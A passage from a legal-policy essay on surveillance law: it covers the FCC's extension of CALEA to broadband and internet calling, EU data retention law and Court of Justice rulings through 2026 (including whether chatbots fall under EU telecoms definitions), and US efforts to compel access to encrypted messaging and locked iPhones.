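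The FCC covered internet calling companies as well as broadband companies because they have different information. A broadband company can copy the packets of a call, but it is unlikely to know that the customer has forwarded the call or added a third person, because only the calling company's servers have that information.

| Service | Position after the 2005 order |
|---|---|
| Broadband by cable, telephone line, satellite, radio or power line | Covered for carrying and routing traffic |
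| Interconnected internet calling | Covered for every call, even one that never touches the telephone network |
| Email | Covered while it travels over the broadband line, exempt in storage |
| Web hosting and looking up web addresses | Exempt |
| Instant messaging and voice chat in online games | Outside the order; the police agencies had not asked for them |
| Calling programs that connect only computers | Outside the order |
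| Internet access that a hotel or café provides to customers | Outside the order, but the company supplying the connection is covered |
| Private networks | Exempt, except that the order covers facilities supporting their connection to a public network |

In the notice that accompanied the order, *Common carrier services*, the FCC asked whether to cover more kinds of internet calling and whether to exempt some broadband companies. According to an FCC (2005) news release, the possible exemptions were for small and rural providers and for networks for educational and research institutions.

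### Two services put to the test

When a customer replaces a dial-up connection with a cable modem, the cable company carries and routes the customer's packets. No commenter on the proposal denied that this was transmission. The cable line also does a job the telephone line used to do, so it meets the FCC's replacement test even if the customer keeps a telephone for voice calls. The public interest factors are no obstacle.

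The exemption therefore covers only part of the cable company's product. The company must be able to copy the customer's packets as they pass, including those of an outgoing email. It does not have to build a tap into the server where incoming email waits, though police can demand that email under the disclosure rules. In effect, police get the same access to the line that they had when the customer used dial-up. This result fits CALEA's purpose closely, but its basis in the wording is weaker, because the FCC had to separate the connection from the service after calling the two inseparable under the other statute.

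Suppose the customer instead calls a sister using a program that connects calls only between computers, as Skype's did at the time. The program's maker keeps a directory that helps the two computers find each other, and the sound then travels between them over their own internet connections. Because the program cannot exchange calls with ordinary telephone numbers, the 2005 order does not cover it.

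It is less clear that the FCC's three tests would have excluded the calling program. A directory supplies addresses, and the FCC had counted equipment with addressing functions as switching. If the customer used to telephone the sister, the program has replaced part of what that customer's telephone did. On the public interest test, the FCC had warned that criminals would move to less regulated services, and the calling program was such a service.

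In 2004 the FCC gave two tentative reasons for leaving these programs out. The first was that a program's users could reach only one another, which made it resemble a private network. That comparison gets weaker as a program grows, and the FCC asked whether a network with an unlimited number of users would still be private. The second was that the programs might be information services. This reason is more persuasive, because CALEA's exemption for electronic messaging expressly includes software for sharing sound between computing devices.

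The test for interconnected calling was easy to apply but produced odd results. If a company let its users both call ordinary telephones and receive calls from them, the order would cover the whole service, including calls between computers. If users could only make calls to ordinary telephones, the order would not cover the service. In both cases the customer's broadband company would have to be able to copy the packets, but it would not have to decrypt them, since it had not encrypted them and held no key.

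### American Council on Education v. FCC

A columnist in Network World expected the order to face "quite a bit of legal second-guessing". The American Council on Education, which represents colleges and universities, led the challenge in the D.C. Circuit, joined by libraries, civil liberties groups and technology companies. Verizon, a telephone company that CALEA already covered, intervened on the FCC's side.

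At the hearing on 5 May 2006, Judge Edwards was so hostile to the FCC that the trade publication RCR Wireless ran the headline *CALEA rules for broadband Internet seem headed back to the FCC*. Five weeks later the court upheld the order two to one, surprising some observers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Affirms FCC CALEA Broadband Order* (2006).

The challengers argued that CALEA exempted broadband because broadband was an information service under the Communications Act and CALEA defined that term in virtually the same way. Writing for the majority in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), Judge Sentelle answered that the Supreme Court had held in the Brand X case only that the FCC could reasonably call broadband an information service under a different statute, not that it had to be one.

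That answer depended on *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision whose rule of deference the Court abandoned in 2024. Under *Chevron*, if a statute was silent or ambiguous on a question, courts had to accept the agency's interpretation as long as it was reasonable. The majority found CALEA ambiguous about services that mix transmission with data processing. It found the FCC's reading reasonable because CALEA is a law enforcement statute, contains the word "insofar" and expressly lets the FCC extend the definition of a carrier. Sentelle wrote that the court could not replace the FCC's reading with an "alternatively plausible (or an even better) one".

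Edwards dissented, writing that the FCC "apparently forgot to read the words of the statute". He argued that every information service reaches its users "via telecommunications", so if the FCC could separate out the telecommunications part and regulate it, the exemption would be "an empty set". He called the FCC's explanation "utter gobbledygook" and wrote that the agency should ask Congress if it wanted more power.

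Edwards overstated the damage to the exemption. A company that hosts web pages and carries no traffic for the public still has no CALEA duties, because its customers reach it over somebody else's connection. His argument about the "irreconcilable tension" was stronger. If the exemption covered broadband, the substantial replacement provision would still have a use, because the FCC could apply it to internet calling. Edwards thought there was "no doubt" that such calls replaced a substantial portion of telephone service, and the FCC had never classed them as an information service under the Communications Act. The challengers complained only that the FCC had failed to classify internet calls, and the majority replied that it had classified them. The legal case for extending CALEA to internet calling was therefore stronger than the case for extending it to broadband, which depended on the majority's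 deference to the FCC.

The universities had a narrower complaint about private networks, which CALEA exempts. The FCC had repeated the exemption in a footnote to its order, but added that CALEA covered the providers of facilities that "support" a private network's connection to the internet. The universities feared that the FCC could use the word "support" to demand changes throughout a campus network. The court refused to rule on what it called "unfounded fears" and told them to sue if the FCC ever made such a demand.

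The council said it was encouraged that the court had recognised the exemption, Yost reported for the Associated Press. But a university that ran its own link to the internet could not be sure whether CALEA covered the equipment at the edge of its network. Lawyers at K&L Gates thought the decision suggested the court might reject an attempt to regulate such equipment. They noted that businesses with their own worldwide networks faced the same uncertainty.

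Senator Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, told reporters that the ruling contradicted what Congress had intended. Leahy objected to using a statute designed for the telephones of 1994 to regulate the internet twelve years later, Yost reported. In July the challengers asked the full court to reconsider (Center for Democracy & Technology, *Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, 2006), but the ruling stood.

### The 2007 deadline and the bill

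On 3 May 2006, two days before the hearing, the FCC adopted a second order on how companies were to comply, without waiting for the court. They had 18 months from 14 November 2005, so the deadline was 14 May 2007. USTelecom, a trade association for telephone companies, wanted the 18 months to start only when the second order took effect. The FCC refused and kept one date for every covered company, so that criminals could not move to networks with later deadlines.

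Companies thus had a firm deadline before they had a complete specification. CALEA requires carriers to deliver call-identifying information, but the FCC had defined the term only for telephone networks. It declined to define it for internet traffic and left that to industry standards bodies, citing the D.C. Circuit's 2000 ruling that industry should have the first attempt. It acknowledged that standards for newer kinds of broadband did not yet exist, but suggested that some companies could meet the deadline by installing new software or placing probes in their networks to copy traffic.

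The FCC confirmed that carriers must pay the cost of compliance for equipment installed after 1 January 1995. This included most broadband equipment, so the covered companies could expect little of the money that Congress had authorised for older switches. They also could not easily get more time, because the FCC allowed one of the main types of extension only for equipment in service before 25 October 1998. In their petition, the police agencies had suggested that carriers could add a charge to customers' bills, but had objected to carriers recovering construction costs through the fees they charge police for each tap.

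The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), one of the challengers, argued that the government had never shown a need for the mandate. Courts had reported only 12 orders for internet wiretaps in 2003, 12 in 2004 and eight in 2005, and the official report mentioned no difficulty in carrying them out. Those figures leave out secret intelligence surveillance, and investigators may not seek an order for a tap they expect to fail. But the FCC's own order also lends some support to EFF's argument. To show that the mandate would not hurt the industry, the FCC had noted that many broadband companies were helping police with similar capabilities before the law required it.

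## Data retention in Europe, from phone records to messaging apps, 2002 to 2026

While the FCC was extending the American duty to build tappable networks, the European Union was requiring communications companies to keep records about all their customers. The EU's retention rules began as an exception to a privacy law, the e-Privacy Directive of 2002. (A directive is an EU law that member states must write into their own.) It obliged telephone and internet companies to erase or anonymise traffic data, such as the numbers a customer dialled and the times of the calls, once they no longer needed it to carry a call or send a bill. Article 15 let member states depart from this rule for national security and criminal investigations, including by making companies keep data for a limited period. Governments and courts have argued ever since about how much that exception allows.

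### What the 2006 directive made companies keep

Only some member states used the exception. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, EU leaders asked their ministers to draw up common rules, and the London bombings of July 2005 added urgency. The EU adopted the Data Retention Directive in March 2006.

For each telephone call, companies had to record who called whom, when, for how long, on what equipment and, for a mobile phone, from which cell the call began. For internet access, email and internet calls, they had to record which customer was using which internet address and when that customer logged on and off. The duty covered only data that a company already generated or processed in running its service, and it excluded content. Each member state chose a retention period between six months and two years. The directive's stated purpose was to help fight "serious crime", and each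 state decided which offences that term covered.

The EU passed the directive as a single-market measure, which did not require every government's consent. It argued that companies operating in several countries had to keep different data and faced different costs in each. Ireland complained that the directive's real subject was crime, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected the complaint in 2009. That case did not raise the question of privacy, which the Court ruled on five years later.

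### How the Court of Justice limited retention

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court annulled the directive. It heard the case, brought by an Irish civil liberties group, together with an Austrian one from a provincial government and more than 11,000 individuals. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that retained data could help. They also found that the directive left the "essence" of the right to privacy intact, because companies were not keeping the content of communications. But they found it too broad, because it covered almost everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime and people, such as lawyers, who owe their clients secrecy. They also objected that the directive did not require police to get approval from a court or independent body before seeing the data, and that it did not match the length of storage to the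 usefulness of each kind of data.

Because the Court listed these faults together, governments could argue that keeping everyone's data would be lawful if the rules on police access were strict enough. National retention laws also stayed in force, since the Court had struck down only the directive. The day after the judgment, the Swedish telephone company Tele2 told its regulator that it would stop keeping the data, and the regulator ordered it to continue. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), which joined that dispute to a challenge by British politicians, the Court rejected the governments' argument. It held that storing the data interferes with privacy whatever happens to the data later, so a national law may not impose "general and indiscriminate" retention of traffic and location data to fight crime. States could still require targeted retention to fight serious crime, for example of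 data about people linked to a plot or from an area with a high risk of serious offences.

Police objected that they cannot target people they do not yet suspect. The Court knew of such objections, since about 20 member states had made submissions in its main retention cases, according to a French Senate committee cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court made some concessions. It ranked data by how much they reveal about a person and the state's purposes by importance. States could now make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data during a genuine threat to national security. To fight serious crime, they could also make companies keep everyone's source IP address, the internet address from which a device connected. The Court treated this address as less sensitive because it identifies only one party to a communication.

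Shortening the storage period does not make a general retention duty lawful. In 2022 the Court ruled against a German law that required providers to keep traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. The same year, in the case of an Irishman convicted of murder, it held that police may not use data kept for national security to investigate serious crimes that do not threaten national security.

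The Court loosened its rule on IP addresses in 2024, in a second case brought by La Quadrature du Net. The case concerned a French agency that warns people whose internet connections are used to share copyrighted files. Copyright holders collect the IP addresses, and the agency asks internet companies which customer was using each one at the time. The 2020 judgment seemed to rule this out, because file-sharing is not serious crime. The Court allowed it on condition that companies store the addresses strictly apart from their other data, so that nobody can combine the two into a picture of someone's private life. It reasoned that the address may be the only lead when an offence is committed entirely online.

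These judgments leave the following rules on what a state may require companies to keep:

| Data | To protect national security | To fight serious crime | To fight any crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | Everyone's, while a genuine threat is present or foreseeable, for a limited time and subject to independent review | Targeted by person, place or similar criteria, or frozen for a case | Not allowed |
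| Source IP addresses | Everyone's | Everyone's, for no longer than strictly necessary | Everyone's, if companies keep them strictly apart from other data |
| Subscribers' identity | Everyone's | Everyone's | Everyone's |

The 2020 judgment also let states order companies to run automated analysis of all their users' traffic and location data, but only for national security. The software must use criteria fixed in advance, not self-learning models, and a person must check each match.

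### What governments did with the exceptions

Several governments have turned the exceptions into something close to general retention. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention plans*, write that retention for national security has in effect become permanent in France and Denmark. Belgium adopted targeted retention by area in 2022, but they say its criteria cover almost the whole country. Both work for groups that campaign against retention. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite a scholar who similarly argues that France has turned the exception into the rule, though France's two highest courts consider its approach legitimate. French investigators can also apparently freeze data from the national security store and use it in criminal cases, which seems to conflict with the Court's 2022 ruling.

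Germany has had no retention mandate in force since 2010 because of constitutional challenges. A government bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026), would require internet access companies to keep customers' IP addresses for three months, along with some port numbers, which distinguish customers who share an address. The detectives' union BDK argues that companies now often keep addresses for only a few days, and that the bill involves no content or movement data. Experts disagreed sharply about the bill at a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). The bill was still before parliament on 16 November, when the Pirate Party's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) urged lawmakers to reject it.

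The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, defended the bill as the minimum the 2024 judgment requires, arguing that without retention there would be a real danger of "systemic impunity". This overstates the judgment. The Court used the phrase to explain why a state may keep IP addresses for minor offences. It remains unsettled whether states ever have a duty to require retention. Scholars also disagree about the judgment's scope. Some see a reversal of the Court's earlier position, and others see a ruling confined to one French agency.

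In September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the Court of Justice of the European Union, proposed the widest reading so far. The case concerns Belgian rules that let communications companies keep traffic and location data to detect fraud and security breaches. According to the Court's press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), Szpunar would extend the 2024 reasoning to all traffic and location data, so that a state could require general retention if companies kept each category strictly apart throughout the retention period. He found that the Belgian law failed this test, partly because it let companies decide what to keep and for how long.

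Berthélémy and Lund object that Szpunar's approach would undo the protection the Court has built since 2014. They concede that he identified a real problem, since companies must now keep several overlapping stores of data, one for each purpose, and each store can leak. But separation protects some data better than others. An IP address on its own reveals little, while a list of calls to an addiction clinic is revealing even if nobody combines it with other data. The Court has not yet ruled. If it follows Szpunar, the top right-hand cell of the table will change from "not allowed" to "allowed with separation", and most of what the 2006 directive required could return.

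### From carrying signals to connecting people

The e-Privacy Directive's exception, and the limits the Court has put on it, apply to providers of an "electronic communications service". Until December 2020, EU law defined this as a service, normally paid for, that consists "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals" over a network. In June 2019 the Court ruled on whether two internet products met this definition.

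Germany's telecoms regulator had told Google in 2012 to register Gmail as a telecommunications service. Google's servers break emails into packets and send them out over the internet, so Google takes some part in conveying signals. The Court held that this was not enough to make Gmail a telecommunications service, because internet access companies and network operators do most of the work of carrying the signals.

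SkypeOut let Skype's users call ordinary telephone numbers from a computer, and Belgium's regulator wanted Skype to register it. Skype replied that telephone companies carried the calls and that it only supplied software. The Court ruled against Skype because the company charged users for the calls and paid telephone companies to complete them, which made it responsible to its users for the transmission. SkypeOut would not have met the FCC's 2005 test for interconnected calling because it handled only outgoing calls.

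The German regulator had tried to extend an old definition by interpretation, as the FCC did in 2005, but no doctrine required the Court to defer to the regulator. By then the EU had chosen to amend the definition instead. The European Electronic Communications Code, which was adopted in December 2018 and had to be put into national law by 21 December 2020, added a category called "interpersonal communications services". A service belongs to this category, whether or not it carries signals, if it enables "direct interpersonal and interactive exchange of information" between a finite number of persons and the people who start or join the communication decide who receives it. The category covers email and messaging apps, including "over-the-top" services, which run over someone else's internet connection.

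The e-Privacy Directive borrows its definitions from telecoms law, so its scope grew on the same date. Messaging companies immediately had to keep communications confidential and delete traffic data they no longer needed. The Code also let states apply national retention laws to them under Article 15, though it did not itself require them to retain anything. Many states have not used this power, and some messaging companies have no national duty to collect metadata and do not collect it voluntarily.

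The same confidentiality rule would have stopped messaging companies from scanning private messages for child abuse images, so the EU created a temporary exemption in 2021. Scanning differs from retention because it examines content to find offences. In June 2026 governments were considering how to revive the exemption (Euronews, *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime*, 2026). The exemption now runs to 2028.

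### Whether a chatbot exchange fits the Code

When a drug suspect asks a chatbot about customs checks, the exchange easily meets most of the Code's definition. The service counts as "normally provided for remuneration" even if the suspect uses a free version, because the Code's recitals (its explanatory preamble) treat payment in personal data or exposure to advertising as remuneration. The exchange of information is direct and interactive, and the suspect decides where the question goes.

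The requirement that the exchange take place between persons is hard to meet, because there is nobody at the other end when the suspect uses an AI service. The best argument for coverage comes from the recitals, which include communications involving a company as long as a human being takes part on at least one side. The suspect is a human being and the AI provider is a company, which is legally a person, so on this reading the suspect is communicating with the provider, much as a customer might write to a bank.

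That comparison fails because the customer's email service connects two other parties, the customer and the bank, while the AI provider would have to be both the service that makes the connection and the person at the other end of it. The argument would also cover a bank's website, where a customer types to a company's computer and gets an automatic answer, but the same recital excludes websites. The Code separately excludes services that provide the content they transmit, and a chatbot writes its own answers. An ordinary chatbot therefore falls outside the definition for both reasons, and regulators would need new legislation to include it.

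Some AI products come closer to being covered. If a chatbot lets several users share one conversation, they are exchanging information with one another and have chosen who takes part. The provider could argue that this is a "minor ancillary feature" of another service, which the Code exempts, but the recitals confine that exemption to exceptional cases. An assistant inside a messaging app is a harder case, because the app is already a covered service and the e-Privacy Directive defines a communication as information passing between "parties", a looser word than "persons". A national law that made the app's owner log messages might therefore cover those sent to the assistant, even though the same question typed on the AI provider's own website would not be logged.

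Even a chatbot company covered by retention rules would have to keep very little. Under the Court's rulings, a state investigating serious crime could make it store every user's identity and IP address. The state could require a record of when everyone used the service only if there was a threat to national security. A duty to keep everyone's questions and answers would be harder to justify. EU law forbids any measure that destroys the essence of a right, whatever its purpose, and in 2014 the Court found the essence of the right to privacy intact because companies were not storing content. The EU's AI Act requires logs for some systems, but with a different aim and legal basis.

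Data kept by internet access companies could also help police identify a chatbot user without any duty on the AI provider. If the provider hands over the IP address a question came from, Germany's bill would let police find out which household was using that address up to three months earlier.

### Whether retention reduces crime

The EU has argued about data retention for two decades with very little evidence that it works. Before the directive passed, critics pointed to the lack of data, and in 2011 the Commission acknowledged that many people still thought the evidence was limited. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, said in *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024) that the value of tracing telecommunications had "not been demonstrated by any empirical data" but that it had no doubt such tracing could be of considerable importance.

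In 2020 the consultancy Milieu studied ten member states for the Commission, using a survey and interviews. Police could not supply precise and reliable figures on how many cases had depended on metadata, though some interviewees described an indirect benefit. In countries with a retention mandate, police most often sought data up to a year old, and elsewhere data three to six months old. Police in countries without a mandate have less reason to request older records, which companies have probably deleted, so this difference does not show that police with a mandate need older data. Only Estonia and Germany had statistics on the age of the data requested. Their retention rules were very different, but in both countries most requests were for data no more than six months old.

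Figures that member states gave the Commission for its 2011 review also support a short mandate better than the periods of a year or more that many states prefer. About 70 per cent of the data were three months old or less when police first asked for them, and about 90 per cent were six months old or less. However, the figures do not show how serious the crimes behind the older requests were, and police argue that online fraud and child abuse often come to light late.

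According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, a study published in 2026 was the first academic attempt to measure the effect of data retention on crime itself. It followed 11 member states from 2000 to 2019 and found that overall crime rates fell after a country introduced retention. The fall was statistically significant, began at least a year later and grew with time. The researchers attributed it to deterrence (people committed fewer crimes when they thought the state was watching) rather than to more arrests and prosecutions.

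This is the strongest evidence so far in favour of retention, but the sample is only eleven countries. Many of them introduced retention at about the same time because the 2006 directive required it, so anything else that changed across Europe in those years could be mistaken for an effect of retention. The finding also does little to support the usual police argument that metadata solves cases. If retention works mainly by making people feel watched, its supposed benefit comes from the same effect on the general population that worried the Court in 2014.

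### The plan for new EU rules

Police and prosecutors make a more practical argument that does not depend on crime rates. In a 2025 report, Europol, the EU's police agency, and Eurojust, its agency for cooperation between prosecutors, warned that companies routinely delete traffic data before a request arrives. How long companies keep the data varies by country, so a cross-border investigation can fail because one company deleted its records sooner than another. In all ten countries Milieu studied, companies kept the time, duration and recipient of a communication, but in only six did they keep the phone's location at the end of it. The EU's cross-border evidence rules, which have applied since August 2026, cannot help investigators obtain data that no company kept.

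The European Commission (2025) says 85 per cent of criminal investigations now rely on electronic evidence. That figure includes seized phones and message content, so it does not measure the need for retained metadata.

In 2023 the European Commission set up an expert group on police access to data. According to the Commission, the group made 42 recommendations in 2024, and its members broadly agreed that the EU needed common retention rules. Governments then asked for a plan, and in June 2025 the Commission published a roadmap in which it promised an impact assessment, the formal study that precedes a legislative proposal. The roadmap also covers interception. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access to data*, the Commission plans to propose easier cross-border requests for live interception by 2027 and look for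 ways to make uncooperative companies comply.

Governments wanted the new rules to cover far more than telephone companies. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath) reports that the 15 member states that answered a 2025 survey supported EU rules for over-the-top services, such as messaging apps, and thought targeted retention insufficient. By late 2025 member states also wanted to include cloud services and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's address by passing traffic through their own servers. This wider list would matter more to AI providers than the addition of messaging, because a chatbot company stores its users' conversations on its servers, as a cloud company stores files, but does not connect people to one another. If EU lawmakers defined cloud services broadly enough, the Code's requirement of communication between persons would no longer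 protect AI providers.

Regulators and companies have asked for a narrower law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, warned that imposing a retention duty on all current and future holders of data could amount to mass surveillance. It also said that the 2024 judgment on IP addresses cannot justify wider retention of traffic and location data. Microsoft wants any duty limited to subscriber details and traffic data that companies already hold. Telecoms companies want common rules because differences between countries are expensive, and they want governments to cover the costs. Civil liberties groups would prefer the Commission to take member states to court for ignoring the existing judgments.

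The plan has since slowed. Cyprus, which chaired the governments' meetings in the first half of 2026, put retention, interception and encryption on its agenda (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026, *Law enforcement access to data to stay as focus area for EU governments*). The Commission had meant to finish its impact assessment by the end of March and suggested that a proposal could follow by the end of June. In July, González Vidal and Mildebrath wrote that the assessment had not appeared and that at least one influential member state had reservations, which made a proposal less certain. On 20 November, Berthélémy and Lund still described the Commission's retention law as a plan, and there is no sign of a published proposal since.

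## Why the American mandate stopped short of messaging, 2010 to 2026

The European Union brought messaging apps under its telecoms rules by changing a definition. In the United States, the FBI campaigned for years, without success, for the same companies to build systems it could tap, which was a harder demand. As of late 2026, CALEA covers the same kinds of company as it did after the FCC's 2005 order.

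### The "going dark" campaign

"Going dark" was the FBI's name for a widening gap between the communications that judges allowed it to intercept and those it could collect. Valerie Caproni, then the FBI's general counsel, told a House subcommittee in February 2011 that the bureau was not asking for new authority, much as Freeh had said of CALEA. The gap was widening because suspects had moved to webmail, social networks and calling programs whose owners had never had to prepare for a wiretap order. These companies still had to help under the wiretap statute's assistance clause, but if a company had no way to isolate one user's messages, agents had to wait for its engineers to build one, if they built one at all.

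The public learned of the government's early plans through the press. The New York Times reported one in 2010, CNET another in 2012 and The Washington Post a third in 2013. Senators wrote the later proposals.

| Proposal | Companies | Duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration plan, 2010 | All services that let people communicate, including foreign ones with American business | Be able to intercept messages and unscramble them | No bill |
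| FBI draft, 2012 | Social networks, webmail, instant messaging and internet calling above a certain size | Alter their code so that police could tap them | No bill |
| FBI plan, 2013 | Online services that received wiretap orders | Find their own way to comply or pay rising fines | No bill |
| Burr-Feinstein draft, 2016 | Makers of devices and software, and anyone who helps people communicate or process or store data | Produce readable data, or help police obtain it, on a court order | Never introduced |
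| Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, 2020 | Large device makers and online services | Be able to decrypt data when served with a warrant | No vote |

The 2013 plan was the cleverest of these because it dropped the technical standard. A company could design its service as it liked, but a court could fine it for failing to carry out a wiretap order. Fines would start at tens of thousands of dollars, and any still unpaid after 90 days would double daily. A large service that expected regular orders would have found it cheaper to build wiretapping capability in advance, so the plan was close to a capability mandate in practice.

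In May 2013 the White House was reportedly close to backing an extension of the mandate to messaging. In June newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency. Hurwitz (2017), in *EncryptionCongress Mod (Apple + CALEA)*, explains how companies and police had avoided a conflict over encryption until then. Companies were free to offer strong encryption, but few people used it much, so police could still get metadata and stored data. Hurwitz finds it ironic that the most influential disclosures, which concerned the bulk collection of unencrypted data, chiefly metadata, renewed engineers' interest in encrypting everything. In September 2014 Apple released a phone operating system that Apple itself could not unlock.

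James Comey, the FBI's director, revived the campaign that autumn. A year later, on 8 October 2015, he told a Senate committee that "the administration is not seeking legislation at this time." The Washington Post reported that Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, had told colleagues in an email that August that Congress was hostile to legislation but might change its mind after a terrorist attack or crime in which encryption had hindered police.

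The available figures did not help the FBI's case. The federal courts' annual report for 2014 listed 3,554 authorised wiretaps. Officials met encryption in 25 of them and failed to decipher it in four. Those counts leave out wiretaps that agents never requested because they expected them to fail, so they understate the problem by an unknown amount. The FBI also said that it had been unable to open 7,775 devices in the year to September 2017, but admitted in May 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The Washington Post put the true figure at between 1,000 and 2,000. Both figures counted locked phones and other devices, so neither measured how many live messages agents were missing.

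### Two locked iPhones

On the day Comey told the Senate there would be no bill, federal prosecutors in New York asked Magistrate Judge James Orenstein to order Apple to unlock an iPhone 5s. Drug agents had seized it sixteen months earlier from Jun Feng, whom a grand jury had indicted for conspiring to sell methamphetamine. The phone ran an older operating system whose lock Apple could still bypass, and Apple had done so for investigators under court order at least 70 times. Prosecutors relied solely on the All Writs Act, which the Supreme Court had used against New York Telephone in 1977. Orenstein declined to sign the order until Apple had a chance to respond. Apple (2015) then argued that the Act did not authorize the order.

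An order under the All Writs Act must be in aid of the court's jurisdiction, "necessary or appropriate", and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". In February 2016, *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc.* (Orenstein 2016) found the first two requirements easily met. Everyone agreed that no statute required Apple to unlock the phone, and prosecutors contended that none forbade a court to order it. Their case therefore rested on the claim that courts may order anything Congress has neither required nor prohibited.

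Orenstein rejected that claim, mainly on this ground. He reasoned that if the only limit were an outright prohibition, Congress could have written "agreeable to the law", and the words "usages" and "principles" would add nothing. He also imagined Congress unanimously voting down a president's bill to grant this very power. On the prosecutors' reading, a judge could grant the power the next day, because Congress had merely refused to create it. That would let the courts legislate, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. In the actual case, the administration had discussed an update to CALEA for months and then decided not to ask for one.

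Orenstein's fallback argument relied on CALEA's exemptions, and he called it "a close call". It assumed that the All Writs Act allows any order that Congress has not prohibited. CALEA exempts information services, and Apple provides such services through iTunes and iMessage. Other statutes set out which companies must help police with live and stored data, and how. Orenstein thought these laws together were so comprehensive that the omission of a company like Apple implied a ban on compelling it.

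This fallback is the weaker half of the opinion. Under the exemption, CALEA's capability requirements "do not apply to" information services, but that does not forbid a court to impose other duties. The House committee that wrote it still expected online services to cooperate with wiretap orders. Prosecutors also pointed out that the exemption depends on the activity. In a passage that Simple Justice's *The Government's Next Bite of the Apple* (2016) quotes, they argued that the relevant activity was making iPhones, and that Apple had conceded that manufacturing was not an information service. Hurwitz, a law professor with no stake in the case, calls Apple's reliance on CALEA "unequivocally wrong" because Congress passed it to preserve interception at carriers' facilities and it has little to do with a phone the police already hold. These objections do not defeat Orenstein's main ground,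 but it requires judges to distinguish ideas Congress has rejected from those it has not yet acted on.

Orenstein also held that an order would be wrong even if the Act allowed one, because every factor that the Supreme Court weighed in 1977 favoured Apple.

Apple faced a far more demanding order in the California case. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate there ordered it to write and sign new software that would disable the protections on an iPhone 5c, so that the FBI could guess the passcode. One of the two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino the previous December had used the phone. In its filing, which HackerNoon's *The All Writs Act and the San Bernardino iPhone Case* reproduces, the government described the Act as a "residual source of authority" for orders that no other statute covers. Unlike New York Telephone, Apple would have had to create a product it did not want to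 exist.

No appeal court ruled on either dispute. In late March the FBI announced that an outside party had opened the California phone. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that an FBI unit had begun asking outside vendors for help only days before the California application, when one of them was already close to a solution. On 7 March prosecutors appealed Orenstein's decision, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*, but they dropped the matter in April after someone gave them the passcode. Orenstein's opinion binds no other judge, and whether a court can make a company write software to defeat its own security remains an open question.

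Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein tried to settle the encryption dispute with a draft bill in April 2016. The draft said the government could not require or prohibit any particular design. But it would have required a company that had encrypted data to produce it in readable form or give whatever help was needed, and a company offering end-to-end encryption cannot do that. The draft's definition also included any company that processes data for others, so on its plain words it would cover today's AI providers. A terrorist attack and a locked phone had by then met Litt's condition, but the White House withheld support and the senators never introduced the bill.

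### The Messenger calls

Two years later prosecutors tried to enforce an ordinary wiretap order against an encrypted app. A task force in Fresno, California, investigating the gang MS-13 wanted to hear suspects' voice calls on Facebook's Messenger, which were end-to-end encrypted. Facebook said it could not comply. In August 2018 the government asked the court to hold Facebook in contempt, and the judge ruled for the company, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

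The judge's reasoning in the Facebook case is still secret. CALEA was little use to prosecutors because it exempts many apps that run only over the internet, according to a Reuters report relayed by Gizmodo. That left the assistance clause in the wiretap statute. The judge may have held that this clause does not require a company to redesign its service, or may have found only that Facebook was not in contempt for failing to do the impossible. Those rulings would have very different consequences for other companies. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer at Stanford, asked the court to release the opinion. Judge Lawrence O'Neill refused in February 2019 because disclosure "would compromise law enforcement efforts in many, if not all, future wiretap investigations", The Washington Times (2019) reported. An appeal court agreed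 with him in a two-page decision, described in *We Won't Find Out How the DOJ Tried to Force Facebook* (Pfefferkorn, 2020). EFF complained that the court had not explained why it could not publish an edited version.

The case also shows how much the police could do without intercepting Messenger calls. Agents were already listening to the suspects' ordinary phone calls and reading their Messenger texts. They reportedly missed three Messenger calls but, according to Sophos, still arrested the suspects who took part in them. A similar investigation would be harder today because Facebook's owner, Meta, began encrypting personal Messenger texts end to end by default in December 2023.

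### Retention bills and the telephone exception

Congress was also unwilling to make internet companies keep records. A 2009 bill would have required providers of communication and remote computing services to keep for two years the information that identifies who was using each temporary internet address. Lamar Smith, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, introduced another bill in 2011, aimed at child abuse images. It originally required internet providers to keep address logs for 18 months, which the committee cut to a year before approving the bill 19 to 10. The full House never voted on it. Both bills applied to roughly the data that the EU's Court of Justice now lets member states make companies keep for everyone, and neither covered the content of communications or the sites people visited.

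The main American precedent is older and much narrower. Since 1986 the FCC has required carriers that bill for long-distance calls to keep records for 18 months: the caller's name, address and number, the number called, and the date, time and length of the call. The Justice Department had asked for a longer period than the previous rule required. This is a true retention mandate, but it depends on billing, and by 2006 the department was complaining that flat-rate plans had made it less useful because companies no longer needed to itemise calls. EPIC asked the FCC to repeal the rule in 2015. The same year Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records and left the records with the carriers, but did not require the carriers to keep them for longer.

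Police have therefore had to rely on preservation orders and on the data American companies choose to keep. The companies keep a great deal for their own reasons, so this is less of a handicap than it sounds.

### Salt Typhoon

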